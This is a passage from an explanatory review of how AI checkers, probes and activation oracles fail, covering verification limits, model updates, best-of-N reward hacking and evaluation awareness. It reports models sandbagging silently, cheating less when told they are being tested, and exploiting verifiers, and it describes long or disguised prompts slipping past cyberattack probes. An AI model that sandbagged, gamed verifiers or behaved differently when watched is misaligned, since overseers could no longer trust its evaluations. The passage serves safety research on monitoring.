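1. Put the network's parts in a list. With all of them present the circuit works, and with none it fails.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what is left.
3. If it still works, remove half of the remaining parts. If it fails, put back half of the parts just removed.
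4. Continue until the circuit works but removing the next part on the list breaks it.

For a million parts, this takes about 20 tests. Trying to remove each part once would take a million tests, and repeating that process until no single part can be removed could take on the order of a trillion, according to the formula that Hadad and colleagues give. But each test is a hard verification problem if it has to certify the circuit for a whole region of inputs.

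These theorems concern the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the difficult networks might be very different from those that training produces. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. Reluplex sometimes has to split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that this is often unnecessary.

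Adolfi and colleagues still consider the worst case the right place to start, because so little is known about which networks are easy. They also think existing experiments suggest that the difficulty occurs in practice. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to keep improving but say they remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

Some networks could be computationally hard to verify. In Christiano's example, a verifier would have to factor RSA-2048 to find the dangerous input. But computational hardness doesn't explain the loose bounds for finding the largest of four numbers, since brute force is feasible there.

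### Explanations as large as the model

An explanation can be larger than the model and still shorten a proof, as long as using it takes less work than running the model on every input. Gross pointed out that a crosscoder with more parameters than the model might still save work if only a few of its features are active on each input. For the same reason, he expects proofs to be easier for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token. He compared the length of a proof for DeepSeek-V3 to one for an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters, although DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion.

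An explanation of a model's behavior must include whatever the model has memorized that affects the result. A million unrelated facts have no common pattern that would make them shorter to state. Under ARC's surprise accounting, a lookup table can serve as the explanation if nothing simpler exists. A complete explanation would therefore have to grow as models learn more facts.

Gross expected little from current explanations of large models. He thought a proof could treat two capitalizations of the same word as one case, but merging cases in pairs can save at most half the work of brute force. He expected most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" to make the bound vacuous.

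Finding the explanation takes work too. Before a crosscoder proof can begin, someone has to run the model on the whole dataset and record which features are active at every token. Gross said this takes an extreme amount of computation, though he thought using only a sample could reduce it. Finding circuits can also take a lot of human labour, even in networks designed to be easy to interpret.

### Changing the network to suit the proof

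Gross said in 2025 that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. He does not expect useful proofs about models as companies now train them, but he thinks they may be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to change the model.

The easiest change is to remove noise that does nothing. In the largest-number network, Gross thinks keeping only the rank-one part of the attention table slightly improves accuracy, so further training might remove the rest. He was advising projects that tried to suppress such noise through fine-tuning. Ladner and Althoff's retrained autoencoder offers some support for this approach, since its certified error limit fell sharply but was still too large to be useful.

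Fine-tuning can't remove a feature that interferes in one place but is needed in another. Gross suggests handling this case by replacing random arrangements of directions with systematic ones. Mathematicians know how to construct 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions so that any two are either at right angles or overlap by exactly 1/32. The construction guarantees this without a check of each pair. With 20 active features of equal strength, the worst possible interference is 19/32, or 0.59 times the signal, compared with 3.4 times for the random directions. Gross did not describe a way to rearrange a trained language model like this.

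ARC would keep the noise without assuming the worst case. In the 30-layer example, it would use the estimate of 0.05 instead of the worst-case limit of 10.7 million, and accept that the estimate will be wrong if the errors are related. Gross favours a compromise, using proofs for the parts of a network that have a known structure, and sampling or similar methods for the rest.

Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and checking that they are small. If 3,000 random entries are all small, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the entries are large. In a matrix with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, that still allows 2.5 million large entries, so the method is better suited to claims about average performance than to claims about every input. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out how to combine samples when several paths through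 the network use the same matrices.

### Training networks with few connections

A more radical option is to train a network with much less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These zeros should help with proofs because a weight of exactly zero adds no error term.

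They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so there are few places where something unexpected could interfere.

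Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly, which it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

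None of this is yet a guarantee. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with the rest of the network held at its average activations, but a proof would have to consider the worst values. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to understand. They warn that circuits for complex behaviour could be extremely large and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

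Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope sparse models can reach the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They have also trained sparse models to imitate the internal calculations of ordinary models, with early success on two simple tasks.

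ARC's pessimism about proofs conflicts less with Gross's view than it seems. Gross is mainly hopeful about networks that developers have altered to make proofs easier, while ARC wants a method that works on ordinarily trained networks. A provable network that cost at least 100 times as much as an ordinary one might be worth building for a narrow, critical job, but it could not replace a general-purpose language model.

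## When does a trained checker stop being reliable?

Probes and output verifiers don't come with proofs, so they avoid the obstacles to proving things about large networks. But their measured accuracy may not hold in use, because developers measure it on particular inputs and one version of the model, and both change once people start using the system.

### Longer prompts and disguised requests

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, made by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the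 long ones.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. With 200 other tokens, the average is 0.67 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe doesn't flag it.

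Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that respond to the most suspicious part of a prompt. The probe they selected for further tests calculates a weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, the score is 4 however long the prompt is.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt has more places where a false alarm can occur. If a harmless run of 10 tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and the runs were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 of them would set off an alarm 59% of the time. One of the new designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe avoided most of this:

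| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
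| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The gradual attacks are conversations that become harmful over several turns. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each harmful request into a story. The selected probe almost solved the length problem. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe was hardly better than the ordinary attention probe at detecting disguised requests.

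Kramár and colleagues also tried passing prompts the probe was unsure about to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. This can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores low, because that prompt is never sent to Flash. Google has used these findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

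Probes can also depend on words that reveal the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their AUROC was 0.89 when the text could include clues such as instructions to sandbag or reasoning about it. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. For biased answers, it fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Similarly, earlier work cited by Anthropic found that lie detectors did not generalize from one type of lie to another.

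### After a model update

Further training can move the information a probe reads to a different direction in the activation vector, so the probe's old weights pick up less of it.

Suppose harmful prompts have average activations of (2, 0) and safe ones (−2, 0), with random variation of standard deviation 1 in each number. A probe that reads only the first number has an AUROC of 0.998. After an update, the averages are (0.5, 1.9) and (−0.5, −1.9). The two groups are still almost as far apart as before, but the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.76. A probe refitted to the new activations would reach 0.997.

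A probe trained on a language model can become less reliable when the model is updated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the AUROC of probes fitted to Qwen2.5-3B fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 after a small amount of further training on refusing harmful requests. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, caused no comparable drop. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the model but represented differently. The damage also depended on what the update taught the model. Training aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information.

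A probe can rank cases as well as before and still raise too many or too few alarms. If safe prompts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an update adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold that used to flag 5% of safe prompts now flags 12.6%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a study in which compressing a model lowered a probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold. It also reports a milder case, in which a probe's false-alarm rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two after a move from Qwen2.5-7B to the version trained to follow instructions.

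A probe can stay reliable after the model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts still worked on models trained on another model's outputs, even though the internal representation had rotated. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), researchers fitted a probe 200,000 steps into a model's training to predict the model's success on benchmark questions from its activations. The probe still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end of the model's training.

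The position at which a probe reads activations may explain some of the disagreement. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes for who wrote a text to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The probes transferred with little loss when they read activations at the text itself. They transferred only partly at the final position, where the model forms its answer, and hardly at all for one model on newspaper text. Correctness probes often read that final position, so developers should be especially careful to retest them after an update.

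### An oracle trained on a model with the same fault

A more ambitious checker, called an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a copy of the model being studied, with a small set of extra trained weights. Researchers can reuse it on later versions of that model.

Researchers usually test an oracle by training it on a well-behaved model, training another copy of that model to behave strangely, and checking whether the oracle reveals the strange behaviour. In *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform Without a Safe Base Model*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the oracle's starting model already has the unwanted behaviour.

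They used versions of OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters, that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. There were seven versions of each, produced by different training methods. The researchers gave them prompts unrelated to either subject. They then gave each oracle the difference between the activations of the model under test and those of the oracle's starting model. A language model read the oracle's descriptions and tried to identify the behaviour. Its approximate success rates were:

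| Oracle's starting model | Italian food preference found | Submarine fixation found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OLMo 2 | 65% | 69% |
| Italian food version | 19% | 70% |
| Submarine version | 57% | 3% |

Each oracle could detect the other behaviour but usually missed its own. Subtracting the activations of a model with the same behaviour may have removed some of the signal, which might explain part of this. But each oracle also did worst on its own behaviour without the subtraction, although all three did poorly in that test.

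A second experiment, without subtraction, used versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the prompts asked for hints, an oracle built on ordinary Gemma recovered the word 38.8% of the time. Oracles built on the trained versions recovered their own version's word 21.6% of the time and other versions' words 26.7% of the time.

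Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the oracles learn to ignore features that are present in every training example. The correct answers in training concern the topic of each prompt and never mention such features. If the starting model always has a trace of Italian food in its activations, the oracle learns to treat that trace as background. They offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is the cause.

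They also call their experiment a worst case, because the starting models had the behaviour at full strength. But some unwanted behaviours emerge early in training, and developers may have no earlier version of the model without them. An oracle reused for many audits would then have the same blind spot in all of them.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found other problems with public oracles. They often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for specifics. Some of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation, which a checker could have read directly.

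### Choosing the answer with the highest score

A checker can become less reliable even if the model and the questions stay the same. When developers keep whichever of many answers the checker scores highest, they select for good answers but also for bad ones that the checker overrates.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are wrong and get low scores, and 1% are wrong but get the highest scores of all. The checker's AUROC is an excellent 0.975. With N answers, the chosen one is right only if there is at least one right answer and none of the convincing errors. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ:

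| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% |
| 20 | 81.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 300 | 4.9% |

If the errors in the scores follow a bell curve and are independent of an answer's quality, the chosen answer keeps getting better on average as N grows, although its score still overstates its quality. When errors vary as much as quality does, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The chosen answer gets worse with larger N only if there is something like the convincing errors in the example, which are rare but score extremely well.

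*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the effect in models that control robots. A verifier predicted how well each proposed action would turn out, and the robot carried out the action with the best prediction. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier. In one group of tasks about human safety, the robot completed 82% of tasks safely when choosing from 30 actions but 70% when choosing from 75. Safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task that involved handing over a soda, success fell from 50% with 5 actions to 10% with 75.

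The researchers chose these cases because they showed the problem clearly. Across all 60 cases, going from one action to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The faulty verifier therefore gave about half of the possible improvement. It reduced violations much less, from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with a drop to 4.5% with the perfect verifier.

Results for language models are also mixed. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers on some datasets but eventually fell on others, where stopping the search early reduced the loss. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies another remedy, subtracting an allowance for possible error from each score before choosing an answer. To measure the error rate of the chosen answers, a developer also has to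 label a sample of them, because the checker's error rates on ordinary answers no longer apply.

Training a model on a checker's verdicts repeatedly rewards the answers the checker accepts, including wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked how many answers a fallible verifier accepted and how many were right. When half of the accepted answers exploited the verifier's mistakes at the start, acceptance rose with training while correctness fell throughout, but when only a tenth did, both rose. Because acceptance rises either way, a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the verifier's verdicts alone. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a probe can also make the probe uninformative when the probe stays fixed during training.

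### Questions that nobody can grade

A checker learns from cases that people can judge, but it would be most useful for cases they can't. It may learn to predict people's judgments instead of the truth, because the two are nearly the same on easy cases.

Suppose experts label 1,000 easy answers and get 990 right. A checker that always detects the truth disagrees with 10 of the labels, while one that always predicts the experts' verdict disagrees with none. Training therefore slightly favours the second checker. On hard questions where the experts would be right only 60% of the time, that checker would do no better, and there would be no trustworthy labels to reveal the problem.

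Researchers can test part of this by training a checker on easy questions and then trying it on hard ones whose answers they know. In an early experiment, the non-profit research group EleutherAI used models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, but not when "Alice" did. Detectors trained only on easy examples identified the unusual behaviour on hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95.

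The detector's transfer from easy to hard questions is encouraging but limited evidence. EleutherAI points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying the name in the prompt, and the same names appear in both sets of questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a detector of ordinary mistakes would also transfer.

More recent results for checkers that read answers are less encouraging. For example, Claude Haiku's verdicts stopped being useful when Sedoc and colleagues moved to harder questions. This shows that a checker's performance at one level of difficulty can poorly predict its performance at the next, although it was not a pure test of transfer because Haiku had no special training on easy questions. No experiment of this kind can directly test questions that nobody can grade, since even the hardest benchmark questions have known answers.

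### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if a model acts the same way in use as it does during testing. This is becoming harder to assume. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

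A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

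Other evidence suggests that just mentioning a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This is a tentative result from a couple of days' work on one environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a tester badly underestimate how often the model cheats.

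White-box checkers have one clear advantage here, because they can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested even when the model doesn't say so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested is significant and not always verbalized. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity during its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that the investigation linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

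However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. A figure of 43% is a reason to trust the audit less, but it isn't enough to correct the results. Researchers can get closer to an estimate by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and seeing what the model does differently.

A probe also can't detect misconduct that doesn't happen. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its activations may contain no sign of what it would do otherwise. The probes tested on silent sandbagging also failed, and that is the kind of concealed behaviour a tester would want them to catch.

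Because probes take little compute, developers can also run them during ordinary use, when inputs contain fewer signs of a test. But developers often train a probe and set its threshold on examples from tests. If signs of a test change a model's activations, ordinary use is another kind of new data, and developers need labelled examples from it to check whether the probe still works.
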